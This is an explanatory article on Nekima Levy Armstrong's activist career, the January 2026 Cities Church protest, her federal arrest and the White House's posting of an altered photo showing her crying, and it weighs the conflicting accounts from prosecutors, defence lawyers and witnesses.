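# The arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong and the photograph posted by Kristi Noem, January 2026

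## Who Nekima Levy Armstrong is

Nekima Levy Armstrong is a civil rights attorney in Minneapolis, a former law professor and one of the best-known protest organisers in Minnesota. On Sunday 18 January 2026, she and other demonstrators interrupted a service at Cities Church in St. Paul because, they said, one of its pastors ran the local immigration enforcement office. Federal agents arrested her on 22 January. That morning, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account posted a photograph of Levy Armstrong under arrest, looking composed. About half an hour later, the White House account posted a copy altered to show her crying. Gottfried (2026) reported in *3 arrested after St. Paul church protest released from jail* that she left jail with two other protesters on 23 January. She released her own video of the arrest the same day, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026).

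Noem, a former governor of South Dakota, headed the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in January 2026. DHS is responsible for border security and immigration, and its agency Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) is ICE's criminal investigation arm. HSI and FBI agents made the arrest together, according to Noem's post, which the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation reproduced.

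Noem wrote that Levy Armstrong had "played a key role in orchestrating" the church protest. The Star Tribune's *Feds arrest activists involved in St. Paul church disruption* (2026) reported that Attorney General Pam Bondi used nearly the same words. Levy Armstrong had been organising protests in the Minneapolis and St. Paul area since 2014, and prosecutors had charged her over it before.

### Mississippi, Los Angeles and law school

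Levy Armstrong was born in Jackson, Mississippi, in 1976. Published accounts of her childhood rest largely on several interviews she has given. Reports up to her 2017 campaign for mayor use the name Nekima Levy-Pounds. She said in WISH-TV's *Civil rights lawyer talks Black History Month and fighting for justice* that her grandmother picked cotton as a girl, and the family moved to South Central Los Angeles when Levy Armstrong was eight. The Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder's *Nekima Levy Armstrong*, a profile in a Black newspaper in Minneapolis, describes the neighbourhood in the early years of the War on Drugs, when young Black men were repeatedly going through the courts. She had decided to become a lawyer by the age of nine.

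Levy Armstrong received a full scholarship to Brooks School in Massachusetts through a programme that places students of colour in elite preparatory schools. Around that time, a Los Angeles shop owner accused Levy Armstrong's former classmate Latasha Harlins of stealing, then shot and killed her. A camera recorded the shooting, but the shop owner served no jail time. Levy Armstrong said in *The Power of Faith, the Necessity of Justice*, a 2015 University of St. Thomas magazine profile, that the case had "a huge impact" on her life and work. She linked it to later killings of unarmed Black people that were also recorded on video and for which no one was held to account.

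She earned a degree in African American studies at the University of Southern California and a law degree at the University of Illinois. At Illinois, she represented poor clients through the law school's civil litigation clinic and later supervised other students there. She then held a legal fellowship in Washington.

### The professor and her clinic

In 2003, at 27, she joined the law faculty of the University of St. Thomas, a Catholic university with its law school in Minneapolis, to run a family law clinic that dealt with domestic violence and child advocacy. By her own account, reading the local Black press turned her away from family law. Its reports of police violence and racial disparity did not fit the progressive Minnesota she had heard about, and she came to call the state "the Jim Crow North".

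Within a few years she had replaced the family law practice with the Community Justice Project, a clinic in which students did research and lobbying on civil rights problems that residents brought to them. One of its first subjects, in 2006, was the disproportionate number of Black people charged with obstructing justice in St. Paul. She and her students worked on it with Nathaniel Khaliq, a former president of the St. Paul NAACP, and helped bring about a change of policy. Khaliq told the university's magazine that dozens of academics had called him over the years and nearly all had taken their information and left, but "Nekima followed through." She also chaired the Minnesota advisory committee to the US Commission on Civil Rights, helped found a non-profit business for young Black men who had been in gangs or the criminal justice system, and wrote about the drug war for a law review.

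The magazine belonged to her employer, so its favorable coverage is unsurprising, but it also included criticism of her. Some members of the public had called for her to leave the faculty, saying a law professor should not break the law. Robert Vischer, the dean, defended her, arguing that respect for the rule of law sometimes requires drawing attention to injustice by breaking a law "in an open and respectful way".

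### The Mall of America case

The protests that provoked those complaints began in 2014. That autumn, after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, the Minneapolis police chief stayed away from a community meeting about policing, citing a security threat. Levy Armstrong disputed that there was any threat and published an open letter on her blog to Mayor Betsy Hodges. MinnPost's *Why mayoral candidate Nekima Levy-Pounds is 'optimistic but cautious' about police reform* (2017) recounts that she asked for an apology, an outside audit of the police department, quarterly progress reports and a public say in the rules for body cameras. Hodges apologised. Levy Armstrong then went to Ferguson as a legal observer, and police tear-gassed her there. When she returned, she advised the young people who were forming Black Lives Matter Minneapolis.

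On 20 December 2014 the group led at least 1,500 people into the Mall of America, a shopping centre in the suburb of Bloomington. The mall is private property and bans political demonstrations. Police arrested about two dozen people, but not Levy Armstrong, who was charged later. MPR News' *Bloomington files charges against 10 in Mall of America protest* (2015) reported that in January the Bloomington city attorney, Sandra Johnson, charged ten people as organisers, with three to eight misdemeanours each. Johnson later charged an eleventh. According to a defence brief published by the ACLU of Minnesota (2015), the complaint described Levy Armstrong as a speaker at the planning meeting who had introduced herself as a lawyer and law professor. Johnson said of the demonstrators, "They knowingly and willingly broke the law." The city had offered them a public space instead.

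Prosecutors first dropped the trespass counts against the organisers, in the summer of 2015. According to Fight Back! News, an activist newspaper, the defence lawyers Jordan Kushner and Bruce Nestor had argued that the mall's loudspeaker announcements told the crowd to "disperse" but did not order it to leave the property. Five counts remained against Levy Armstrong: one of unlawful assembly, and four of aiding and abetting others in trespass, disorderly conduct and two forms of unlawful assembly. She faced up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. Kushner represented her, and she served as her own co-counsel.

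Judge Peter Cahill dismissed all five on 10 November 2015 for lack of probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the organisers had committed a crime. According to Hennepin County District Court's *Order and Memorandum Opinion on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, the protest had been loud but peaceful, with no reports of fighting, damage or injury. The lack of a permit from the mall did not by itself make it an unlawful assembly, and there was not enough evidence that the organisers had helped anyone else to break the law. Cahill rejected the argument that the constitution protects a demonstration in a privately owned mall, because the state's supreme court had already decided that question, about the same mall, in 1999. He also let trespass charges stand against more than a dozen people accused of refusing to leave, and did not accept that "disperse" was too vague in their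 case.

Cahill also wrote that the city's wish to deter future protests by prosecuting the leaders of this one "does not pass constitutional muster". In MPR News' *Charges dismissed against Black Lives Matter leaders for mall protest* (2015), Levy Armstrong said the city had "politically prosecuted" the group, while Bloomington's city manager welcomed the part of the ruling that upheld the mall's status as private property. The 2026 church case also concerns her part in organising a protest on private premises, but it rests on federal statutes that were not at issue in the mall case.

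Two years after Bloomington prosecuted her, Levy Armstrong told MinnPost that she had not thought of herself as an organiser until the city called her one, and that her reaction was "if they're going to charge me as an organizer, I'm gonna become one".

### The NAACP, Jamar Clark and Interstate 94

While the mall case was pending, she won the presidency of the Minneapolis branch of the NAACP, the country's oldest civil rights organisation. Her predecessor, the Rev. Jerry McAfee, did not run again but thought she was the wrong choice. In MPR News' *Activist Levy-Pounds hopes young people energize NAACP* (2015), he granted that marching against the police was "a good thing" but complained that nobody marched in the same numbers over killings within the Black community, saying "black lives got to matter even when black folk kill black folk". Levy Armstrong, who had heard this criticism before,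 answered that people of every race mostly commit violence against others of their own race, and that a Black person who kills another can expect prosecution, while an officer who shoots an unarmed Black person cannot.

McAfee's own critics accused him of letting the branch go dormant, according to the Star Tribune's *Nekima Levy-Pounds announces candidacy to become NAACP leader* (2015). Brett Buckner, an earlier president, expected Levy Armstrong to bring energy and new members. She won unopposed in May 2015, but Jamar Nelson, a community activist who had talked of running himself, said "the wrong woman was chosen", according to MPR News' *Levy-Pounds elected president of Mpls. NAACP* (2015).

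Early on 15 November 2015, five days after Cahill's ruling, a Minneapolis police officer fatally shot Jamar Clark, a 24-year-old Black man. Police said Clark had interfered with an ambulance crew and then struggled with officers. Some witnesses said he was in handcuffs, which police disputed. Levy Armstrong and a team of volunteers went door to door that morning looking for witnesses, then held a press conference about what they had heard.

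The next evening, hundreds of people walked onto Interstate 94 in north Minneapolis and stopped traffic. Sepic (2015), in *51 arrested after I-94 protest*, reported that the northbound lanes were closed for about two and a half hours. The article quoted a State Patrol officer who said that those arrested had ignored several orders to disperse but had cooperated, so police needed no force. The patrol later cut its count from 51 arrests to 42. Levy Armstrong was one of the first people arrested. Organisers had warned the crowd that anyone who stayed might go to jail, and she led a prayer before the police reached her. In CBS News' *Minneapolis NAACP President Speaks Out On I-94 Arrests*, she remembered thinking, "I have to risk arrest at this time." Police held many of the protesters for about five hours. She faced a charge of unlawful assembly, but this case is less well documented than the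 mall case, and MPR News gave no outcome when it mentioned the arrest again six months later.

Protesters also camped outside the police department's Fourth Precinct station for 18 days, until the city cleared them. The camp widened the rift that McAfee had pointed to. MPR News' *Mpls. protesters signal impatience with civil rights 'old guard'* (2015) described how Levy Armstrong used a bullhorn at the precinct to denounce a group of established Black leaders as the "old guard" when they appeared at a press conference with Mayor Hodges. In Fox News' *Prominent young civil rights leader shakes up racial politics amid Minneapolis protests*, a short report from the same weeks, supporters predicted that she would become nationally prominent, while older leaders repeated that she cared only about killings by police.

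Clark's death also changed her career. In May 2016 she announced that she would leave St. Thomas at the end of July to work as a "freedom fighter and advocate for racial and social justice". MPR News' *Levy-Pounds leaving St. Thomas to become full-time 'freedom fighter'* (2016) quoted her as saying that the university had never let angry calls and letters reach her. That autumn she declined to seek a second term at the NAACP and backed Jason Sole, a college teacher, to succeed her, the Star Tribune reported.

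### From the mayoral race to the summer of 2026

She ran for mayor of Minneapolis in 2017, campaigning mainly on policing. She told MinnPost that shootings by officers were rare, but that racial profiling, harassment and excessive force were not. She wanted outside observers at police training and policing tailored to each neighbourhood. She also praised the new police chief, Medaria Arradondo, saying she would have picked him herself. Jacob Frey won the election, and she came fifth.

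After the campaign she worked through the Racial Justice Network, a local activist group she founded, and the Wayfinder Foundation, where she became executive director. She held that post when the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder's *The advocate Nekima Levy Armstrong* (2023) praised her "relentless advocacy for victims of police violence". She is also an ordained pastor, which is relevant to a dispute about disrupting worship. In the mid-2010s she preached every other month at a Minneapolis church, and Word&Way's *Minnesota Church Protest Leader Nekima Levy Armstrong Arrested, Say Federal Officials* introduced her to its religious readers as "attorney, minister, and civil rights activist".

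After a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, Levy Armstrong joined the protests from the start and became a party to a federal complaint by the ACLU over police use of tear gas on demonstrators. A smaller protest on 15 August 2020 drew more criticism. The Racial Justice Network led about a hundred people to the home of Bob Kroll, the head of the Minneapolis police union, to demand his resignation. They also accused his partner, the television reporter Liz Collin, of a conflict of interest in covering police violence. Some protesters beat piñata effigies of the couple, which local journalists condemned as symbolic violence against a woman in their profession. As at Cities Church more than five years later, the protesters took a grievance about law enforcement to a private setting instead of a government building.

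Not all of her causes have been typical of the left. In 2023 she was on the legal team that sued Minneapolis over its 2040 Plan, which had ended single-family-only zoning to try to ease the housing shortage. She argued that the change would harm the environment and leave residents of colour with fewer houses to buy. A county judge ruled against the city that September, and she called the decision a "major victory".

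In January 2025, within a week of Donald Trump's return to office, the Minneapolis retailer Target scaled back its diversity programmes, and Levy Armstrong was among the organisers who called a boycott. Jamal Bryant, a pastor from Atlanta, then started a separate one. The Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder sided with the local organisers and faulted Bryant for acting "without proper coordination or respect". The boycott continued after Levy Armstrong's arrest. *Target's sales may be up* (Wicker, 2026) quotes her in June 2026, when Target was reporting better sales than expected, as saying that many shoppers were still "holding the line".

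By then she was a defendant in federal court. In February she had pleaded not guilty to conspiring against the churchgoers' rights and to violating a law that protects places of worship. On the day of her arrest, the national NAACP (2026) had demanded her release and called her "poised, determined, and unafraid". She kept up her public work while the case went on. When a federal case against another Minneapolis protester, the poet Isabel Lopez, ended with a $25 fee in late June, Levy Armstrong was urging supporters to reject the government's portrayal of protesters, according to the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder's *Federal Charges Against Minneapolis Protest Poet Isabel Lopez Collapse* (2026).

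## What happened at Cities Church on 18 January 2026

The protest took place during Operation Metro Surge, a federal immigration operation in Minneapolis and St. Paul. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that more than 2,000 federal immigration officers were in Minnesota that weekend, and MN Crime reported a later peak of more than 4,000 federal agents. On 7 January an ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and the protesters at Cities Church chanted her name eleven days later. In the church case, the HSI agent Timothy Gerber attributed her death to "her assault on an immigration officer" in his *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint*, but defence lawyers wrote in the *Joint Petition to Disclose Grand Jury Material* (2026) that an agent shot her in the face during an enforcement action.

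### Why the protesters chose this church

Cities Church is a Southern Baptist congregation on Summit Avenue in St. Paul. According to Religion News Service, Levy Armstrong told The Washington Post that the protest was against David Easterwood, a lay pastor and elder there. The day after the protest, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that he was also the acting director of ICE's St. Paul field office. The church's website listed a David Easterwood as a pastor, and his personal details appeared to match those of the ICE official of that name in court filings. The official had appeared beside Noem at a press conference in Minneapolis the previous October. In a court filing on 5 January, he had defended ICE's tactics in Minnesota, including swapping licence plates and spraying protesters with chemical irritants.

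Neither ICE nor the church confirmed the connection at the time. ICE declined to comment on Easterwood's role, and the church's public statement did not mention him, although The Roys Report found that the church's leadership page still listed him three days after the protest. The identification therefore rests on a match between public records, which is good evidence. Fortune reported that Easterwood did not lead the livestreamed part of the service and that it was unclear whether he was in the building.

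Prosecutors later alleged that the plan began with a text message telling one of the defendants that an ICE official was a pastor at the church, and that two defendants then scouted the area and considered whether they could "clog up this whole alleyway". In *Joint Motion to Dismiss Counts One and Two*, Marti, Repp, LaVine and colleagues (2026) answered these allegations one by one for most of the defendants, arguing that the scouting showed no agreement to use force, threats or obstruction against worshippers. Jordan Kushner, who had represented Levy Armstrong in the Mall of America case, signed the motion for her.

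### The recordings

The fullest record of the morning is a livestream by Don Lemon, a former CNN anchor who now runs his own YouTube channel. Lemon says he was there as a journalist, but prosecutors charged him along with the protesters. Gerber and the defence lawyers have both described his footage in detail, but neither side is neutral. Gerber works for ICE, the agency the protesters opposed, and was trying to persuade a judge to issue arrest warrants. The defence lawyers wanted access to secret grand jury records. Facts that appear in both accounts are the most reliable.

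Lemon began filming at about 10 a.m. in the car park of a Cub Foods supermarket, the meeting place announced on Levy Armstrong's Instagram account for "Operation Pullup". Levy Armstrong told him on camera that the operation was "clandestine" and that the group would appear unexpectedly at a key location and "disrupt business as usual". She told the first group, who would sit among the congregation, not to sit together or wear anything that marked them as activists. A second group would follow. Chauntyll Allen, a member of the St. Paul School Board, rehearsed the chants and told drivers to stay "bumper-to-bumper" on the way.

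Levy Armstrong's own words show that she planned a surprise and meant to disrupt something. In his account of this meeting, Gerber quoted no instruction to threaten anyone or block an exit.

A St. Paul police sergeant who had heard about a possible protest sent a unit to the car park, where officers saw the group drive off in a convoy. The sergeant also watched another livestream, on a Black Lives Matter Facebook page, and recognised Levy Armstrong and Allen.

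The group reached the church at about 10:30. Lemon went in with a microphone while his camera operator stayed outside, so his recording of the first minutes has sound from the sanctuary but no picture of it. The defence lawyers gave these times for events in their clip of the livestream:

| Time in the clip | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:05 | Lemon enters the church with audio equipment only |
| 1:54 | A woman interrupts the pastor and asks about another pastor who works for ICE |
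| 2:15 | Protesters chant "Justice for Renee Good", then "Hands up, don't shoot" |
| 3:00 | The camera operator enters; the picture shows protesters chanting and filming |
| 4:02 | Many congregants are leaving, while others appear to pray over the protesters |
| 6:28 | Lemon describes the scene as "kind of mayhem in here" |
| 12:39 | The pastor tells Lemon that protesters interrupted the service |
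| 13:38 | The pastor asks Lemon to leave |
| 20:16 | Lemon leaves, and later goes back in |
| 25:11 | Levy Armstrong and other protesters walk out, chanting |

By this timing, she left about 23 minutes after the interruption. Gerber put the woman's "Excuse me, pastor" one minute and 47 seconds after Lemon entered, which agrees to within two seconds. He did not identify her voice from the audio, but prosecutors later attributed the interruption to Levy Armstrong. The defence lawyers calculated that Lemon stayed for seven minutes after the pastor asked him to go, while Gerber counted about thirteen, perhaps because they were timing different exits.

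Jonathan Parnell, the pastor who leads the church, told Lemon in an interview, "It's shameful to interrupt a public gathering of Christians in worship." He said the church had asked the protesters to leave and they had not. When Lemon brought up the First Amendment, Parnell answered that the congregation was there to worship Jesus and that he had to take care of his church and his family.

The interruption ended the service. The defence lawyers accepted that most of the congregation soon left and that protesters seemed to outnumber those who stayed. As he left, one man told Lemon that the protesters had lost because they had "emptied a house of worship", and that he felt "violated, interrupted, and angry". Police received several calls at about 10:40. When officers arrived, protesters were leaving the building for the driveway, where they chanted for another half hour.

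Estimates of the group's size range from 20 to 40 people. A week later, Fortune (2026) reported about three dozen. The U.S. Department of Justice's summary for possible victims, *United States vs. Levy-Armstrong et al*, gives the number as about 40.

### What congregants reported

The recordings cannot settle some of the most serious claims. Gerber saw three people fall as they left through a side door. A police dispatch record says that a woman who ran out of the church slipped and broke her arm. Gerber believed that he had seen her fall in Lemon's footage, but he inferred this from the two records. The defence lawyers' timeline includes no falls. Gerber's account of the livestream leaves out some calmer moments. One congregant told Lemon that it was good to protest but better to do so peacefully. Asked whether this protest was peaceful, he replied, "it's trespassing." The two men then shook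 hands.

It is harder to establish whether the protesters trapped anyone. The defence lawyers pointed to moments in the video when the doors are wide open and people walk out freely, and to the rows of loose chairs, which were still neat at the end. Gerber, who also watched the church's own broadcast, wrote that some protesters appeared to be obstructing people's movement. A congregant told the FBI the next day that about fifty members were stuck near the front because the aisles were narrow and protesters filled the centre of the room. The congregant also said that protesters blocked the stairs to the childcare area, so that parents could not reach their children. The open doors do not settle that claim, and neither Gerber nor the defence lawyers described any footage of the stairs, so it depends on witnesses.

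The claim that congregants were afraid has better support. A second congregant told the FBI about worrying that protesters had guns under their jackets and hearing only the word "shoot" clearly in the shouting. The full chant on the recordings was "Hands up, don't shoot", a plea against shooting, but someone who caught only the last word had reason to be frightened. A father said he thought this was what a mass shooting would feel like, though he also remembered people singing and praying. These accounts come from an agent's summaries of interviews, and no defence lawyer has yet questioned the witnesses at a trial. But Lemon, who had no reason to favour the prosecution, told his viewers at the time that he could see a young man who was "frightened" and crying.

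Several of the harshest allegations concern one protester, William Kelly. In Lemon's footage he calls the church "the house of the devil", and in another video he yells at a congregant at close range, demanding to know why the person is not protesting. The father remembered Kelly screaming "Nazi". CBN, a Christian broadcaster, highlighted the affidavit's allegation that activists told children their parents were Nazis who would "burn in Hell". Marti and colleagues wrote in a motion that many people might find such remarks "deeply offensive" but that they were not a federal crime. The motion required them to treat the government's allegations as true, so they were not conceding that anyone spoke those words.

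### The church's account and the protesters' account

Two days after the protest, the church published *A Response to the Disruption of Our January 18 Worship Service*, in which Parnell wrote that "agitators" had accosted members of the congregation, frightened children and created "a scene marked by intimidation and threat". He argued that neither the Christian scriptures nor the law protects disrupting worship, and asked local, state and national leaders to defend worship. He also said the church welcomed "respectful dialogue about present issues".

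The church's lawyers have since focused on the protesters' purpose. In *Does the First Amendment Give You the Right to Disrupt a Church*, a commentary in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, the lawyer Renee Carlson called it "absurd" to deny any intent to interfere with worship. She cited the whistles and a chant of "Who shut this down? We shut this down!" The Star Tribune reported that a St. Paul woman, Ann Doucette, has separately sued Levy Armstrong, Lemon and seven others over the disruption.

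Inside the church, Levy Armstrong told Lemon that its leaders could not "pretend to be a house of God while harboring someone" who directed ICE agents. She held those agents responsible for Good's death. "I am a reverend, on top of being a lawyer and an activist," she added. She presented the protest as both a demand to the government and a challenge from one Christian to others about what their faith allowed.

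Lawyers for Levy Armstrong and the other defendants describe a nonviolent political demonstration, held on the Martin Luther King holiday weekend and aimed at ICE policy, not at anyone's religion. They accept that it disrupted a service and that some worshippers may have been afraid, but deny that anyone used force, threatened violence or blocked the way out. Carlson has the stronger case on disruption, since Levy Armstrong announced that aim beforehand. That does not show that the protesters meant to make people fear for their safety, and the recordings described so far contain no explicit threat of violence.

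Religious leaders quickly condemned the protest. Kevin Ezell, president of the Southern Baptists' North American Mission Board, said that no cause justified "the desecration of a sacred space" and that what occurred "was not protest; it was lawless harassment." Some clergy who opposed the government's immigration tactics were also uncomfortable with protests of this kind. Fortune named one such critic of ICE, Brian Kaylor, a minister affiliated with the more moderate Cooperative Baptist Fellowship.

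### The sentence about judgment

In the indictment of February 2026, prosecutors alleged that a defendant interrupted the service with loud declarations that the church was harbouring a "Director of ICE", "indicating that the time for Judgment" had come. Levy Armstrong may or may not have spoken the sentence about judgment. Prosecutors put the ICE title in quotation marks but paraphrased that sentence, and the exact wording matters because the phrase on its own can sound like a warning of violence.

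Parnell had given a fuller version to the grand jury, the panel that hears prosecutors' evidence in private and decides whether to approve charges. Levy Armstrong's lawyers quoted his testimony in a filing of November 2026, document 967 in the case. *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*, an article by Burris for the left-leaning site Alternet, reproduced the main passages. Parnell testified that Levy Armstrong said "we're here to bring judgment and judgment begins in the House of God". He recognised this as a quotation from 1 Peter 4, in the New Testament, which reads in part, "it is time for judgment to begin with God's household". Parnell said he felt compelled to rebuke her publicly, told her "Shame on you" and said she could leave.

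The lawyers argued that the indictment had paraphrased the alleged statement inaccurately and removed its context. They said that judgment comes from God in the biblical passage, so a person quoting it is not promising to punish anyone. Levy Armstrong also denies saying the sentence. According to her lawyers, it is not on any audio recording of the exchange that the government has provided or the defence has obtained. Nor, they said, is Parnell's alleged request that she leave, which she says she never heard. They accepted that the judge could not decide at this stage whether Levy Armstrong or Parnell had spoken the disputed words.

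Parnell's testimony weakens the case for reading the sentence as a threat, because the person she allegedly said it to took it as scripture and answered with a reprimand. It could still be read as a threat, since the words "we're here to bring judgment" are not in the verse and give the protesters a role in the judgment. Other people in the room might also have missed the reference.

The recordings do not capture her saying it, which counts in her favour, but a microphone can miss a remark in a room full of chanting and whistles. Lemon's footage gives some support to Parnell's claim that he asked her to leave. In it, Parnell says, "We asked them to leave," but he was referring to the group, and the remark does not establish that Levy Armstrong heard him.

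### "Riot" and the decision not to bring state charges

The word "riot" comes from federal officials. "If you riot in a place of worship, we will find you," Attorney General Bondi wrote in a post quoted by The Washington Times (2026). Gottfried reported that DHS called Levy Armstrong, Allen and Kelly "ringleaders", and the Justice Department's summary describes a "coordinated takeover-style attack". The federal charges are conspiracy against rights and violating the FACE Act, a 1994 law against using force, threats or physical obstruction at abortion clinics and places of worship. They do not include rioting. St. Paul police went to the church on a call about disorderly conduct. "Protest" or "disruption" fits Gerber's account of the recordings better than "riot", because the account includes shouting, crowding and falls, but no blows by protesters and no damage to the building.

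On the day of the protest, church staff told police that they wanted to press charges if officers could identify the protesters. On 3 June 2026 the St. Paul city attorney, Irene Kao, announced that she would not bring state charges. Her office had reviewed video footage, investigative reports and other material, according to Fox News, and found that "current evidence is insufficient" for criminal charges. Kao said that people should not take the decision as an endorsement of "unlawful behavior or public disorder", KIRO 7 reported, and that the rights to protest and to practise a religion both deserved protection. Her decision did not reject the congregants' accounts of their fear or bind federal prosecutors, whose case against 38 people was still in hearings in November, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026).

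Levy Armstrong told CBS News she was grateful that the city attorney "did not cave to political pressure". Parnell replied that by Kao's logic agitators could invade a mosque, a cathedral or a temple and "Just call it a 'protest.'" He questioned whether her commitment to protecting religious people included evangelical Christians. Six months later, he called continuing protests against his congregation the "new normal for us" in The Christian Post's *Cities Church pastor says vulgar agitators continue to harass congregation weekly* (2026).

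## The arrest at a Minneapolis hotel

Federal agents arrested Levy Armstrong on the morning of Thursday 22 January at the Aloft Hotel in downtown Minneapolis, where the Star Tribune reported that she and Chauntyll Allen were staying. Her husband, Marques Armstrong, filmed the arrest. She does not appear to cry in his video, but it runs for only a little over seven minutes. Most of what is known about the night before the arrest comes from Levy Armstrong, her friends and her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, as does the claim that prosecutors had agreed to let her turn herself in.

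### Surveillance and the wrong woman

Levy Armstrong expected an arrest. She told the Star Tribune on 21 January that Noem had said on Newsmax, a conservative television channel, that arrests would come within hours. Levy Armstrong said she had passed the warning on to the protesters she knew. In a CNN interview after her release, she said that Kushner had asked the US Marshals Service that Wednesday whether there was a warrant for her. The marshals said there was none on file, and the US attorney's office told him nothing. GoTranscript's *Activist recounts surveillance, arrest, and church protest dispute (Full Transcript)* is a machine transcript of the interview that garbles some names and runs speakers together, so it is more reliable for the substance than for the exact words. The criminal complaint may already have existed when Kushner asked, since NACDL's *United States v. Levy-Armstrong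 et al*, a docket list kept by a national association of defence lawyers, dates it 20 January.

Levy Armstrong and Allen had taken hotel rooms because they were receiving threats and did not want agents breaking into their homes with their families there. She said the hotel was also eight minutes from the Minneapolis federal courthouse, where she expected to surrender if a warrant appeared.

Agents were already watching Levy Armstrong and Allen. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Detention Hearing or Bail Required for Two Women* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes at length a court order summarising what the agents saw on 21 January. Levy Armstrong went in and out of the hotel, rolled through stop signs and drove the wrong way in the hotel's alley. She and other women moved between three rooms she had rented, with suitcases and travel bags. Agents also saw Allen carrying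 duffel bags. Prosecutors later cited these observations as signs that the women were preparing to flee, so the government and the defence agree that the surveillance took place.

At about 2 a.m. on 22 January, an agent tackled Satara Strong-Allen, Allen's wife, after mistaking her for Levy Armstrong. Strong-Allen is about six inches shorter and 15 years younger. According to Raw Story's *'Y'all are just incompetent'* (2026), which Max Nesterak wrote for the Minnesota Reformer, she had just left Levy Armstrong's room for her own when an agent came out of the room across the hall and chased her. "There was no 'Freeze,'" Strong-Allen said. "It was literally just tackle." She hit her head on a wall and suffered a concussion, and agents held her for hours although she told them who she was. Kushner said they took her to the Whipple Federal Building before they realised their mistake. She had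 helped to organise the church protest, and prosecutors later charged her too, but agents had no warrant for her that night.

Levy Armstrong had described the same sequence on CNN ten months earlier, the day after it happened, and added that she shut and locked her door when she saw the agent run out. Kushner told reporters about the mistake on the day of the arrest. In an early report, *Civil Rights Activists Arrested After ICE Surveillance and Church Protest* (2026), the Spokesman-Recorder put the tackle at around 3 a.m. on Tuesday 20 January and said that agents had stayed in the lobby after hotel staff asked them to leave. The Tuesday date is probably an error, because Kushner and both women place the tackle in the night before the arrest.

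Levy Armstrong believes that the agents "wanted to attack and assault me". The tackle may have been part of a plan to seize her by force in the middle of the night, or one agent's snap reaction to a person leaving the room he was watching. In either case, agents were trying to catch her several hours before the arrest her husband filmed, and before her lawyer had spoken to the prosecutor about a surrender.

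### The offer to surrender

By her account, Levy Armstrong reached her lawyers early that morning and they discussed how she could turn herself in. Kushner gave his fullest account at a press conference on 29 January, covered in the Spokesman-Recorder's *Federal Officials Broke Surrender Agreement in Arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong* (2026). He said he had proposed that she surrender at the marshals' office in the federal courthouse, and that Dan Rosen, the US attorney for Minnesota, had agreed this was reasonable but later told him that agents would arrest her at the hotel instead. Kushner said the change served no law enforcement or safety purpose and departed from the usual procedure.

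On the day of the arrest he had made a simpler claim, telling Sahan Journal, a Minnesota news site, that he had tried to arrange a surrender and that prosecutors had chosen to arrest her in person. An NPR story carried by GBH (2026), a public broadcaster in Boston, likewise reported that he had offered a surrender and that the Trump administration had insisted on an arrest. Neither report mentions Rosen accepting the offer first. The following evening, Levy Armstrong told CNN that Rosen had agreed to a surrender and had then taken a call from "a higher up in Washington" who said that the FBI must arrest her.

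The later accounts do not contradict the first ones, but they disagree with each other about why officials reversed course. Kushner said on 29 January that officials had given no explanation, while Levy Armstrong had already named a cause. She was not on the call with Rosen, so she presumably learned of it from Kushner. Separate evidence indicates that officials in Washington took a close interest in the case. Sahan Journal reported that agents made the arrests at Attorney General Bondi's direction, and Robert Keenan, the lawyer who asked a judge that day to keep the two women in jail, gave the Justice Department's Washington address. Neither fact shows that anyone telephoned Rosen or overruled him.

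None of these reports includes a reply from Rosen. Keenan's request, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for Review or Reconsideration of Order Setting Conditions of Release/Detention* (2026), does not mention an offer to surrender. He wrote that both women had "fled their local residences and went to local hotels" after the protest. The passages of the judge's order that The Volokh Conspiracy published do not mention an offer either. The government therefore neither confirmed nor denied Kushner's account in that week's reports and court papers, though it may have done so since. In August 2026 defendants moved to dismiss the case for outrageous government misconduct and for vindictive prosecution, and prosecutors opposed both motions in October, according to the NACDL list. If the defence raised the broken agreement in those motions, any answer would be in the prosecutors' oppositions.

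Kushner is the only person known to have given a first-hand account of the conversation with Rosen, and he is Levy Armstrong's lawyer. An offer to surrender helps his client because it undercuts the claim that she was about to run. But he said publicly within hours that he had made the offer, when Rosen could easily have contradicted him, so his account of the offer is fairly strong. Rosen's acceptance and reversal are plausible, but they depend on one interested witness.

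Levy Armstrong's husband also said the government preferred an arrest because "they wanted a spectacle", and he estimated that around 50 agents had come for her. She told CNN that officials were putting on a show because Vice President JD Vance was coming to town. Vance did speak in Minneapolis that day, and before the visit he had said that the church protesters would be "sent to prison so long as we have the power to do so". The timing fits her theory but does not prove it. Better evidence that officials wanted pictures is that one of the agents filmed the arrest.

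### The hotel video

On the day of the arrest, the Spokesman-Recorder (2026) reported that Marques Armstrong said the agents had entered through the back of the hotel. His recording shows several of them approaching his wife. Brook and Raza (2026) described the recording for the Associated Press in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, and CNN broadcast parts of it.

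As the agents come up to her, Levy Armstrong says, "I'm asking you to please treat me with dignity and respect." One of them answers that they have to handcuff her. In the part CNN played, she asks why, and the agent says it is the policy. Meanwhile, another agent holds up a phone and appears to be recording her.

She turns to him and asks why he is recording. "I would ask that you not record," she says, and she tells the agents that she does not want to be "a trophy for MAGA", meaning President Trump's political movement. The filming agent replies, "It's not going to be on Twitter," and adds that it will not appear anywhere similar. In GoTranscript's *Armstrong disputes affidavit, calls church protest peaceful (Full Transcript)*, from another CNN broadcast, this reply comes directly after her trophy remark. According to Brook and Raza, the agent also said, "We don't want to create a false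 narrative."

She also asks whether department policy requires a recording and, if not, whether he can stop. The CNN interview transcript continues with "Yes. Thank you." but does not separate the voices at that point, so it is unclear whether the agent agreed to stop filming.

Levy Armstrong tells the agents that the arrest is "a significant abuse of power" and that they are arresting her because she refuses to be silent about ICE's brutality. The agent with the phone replies that he is not there for a political debate. The agents handcuff her and lead her to a government vehicle. Brook and Raza reported that she did not appear to cry at any point in the video.

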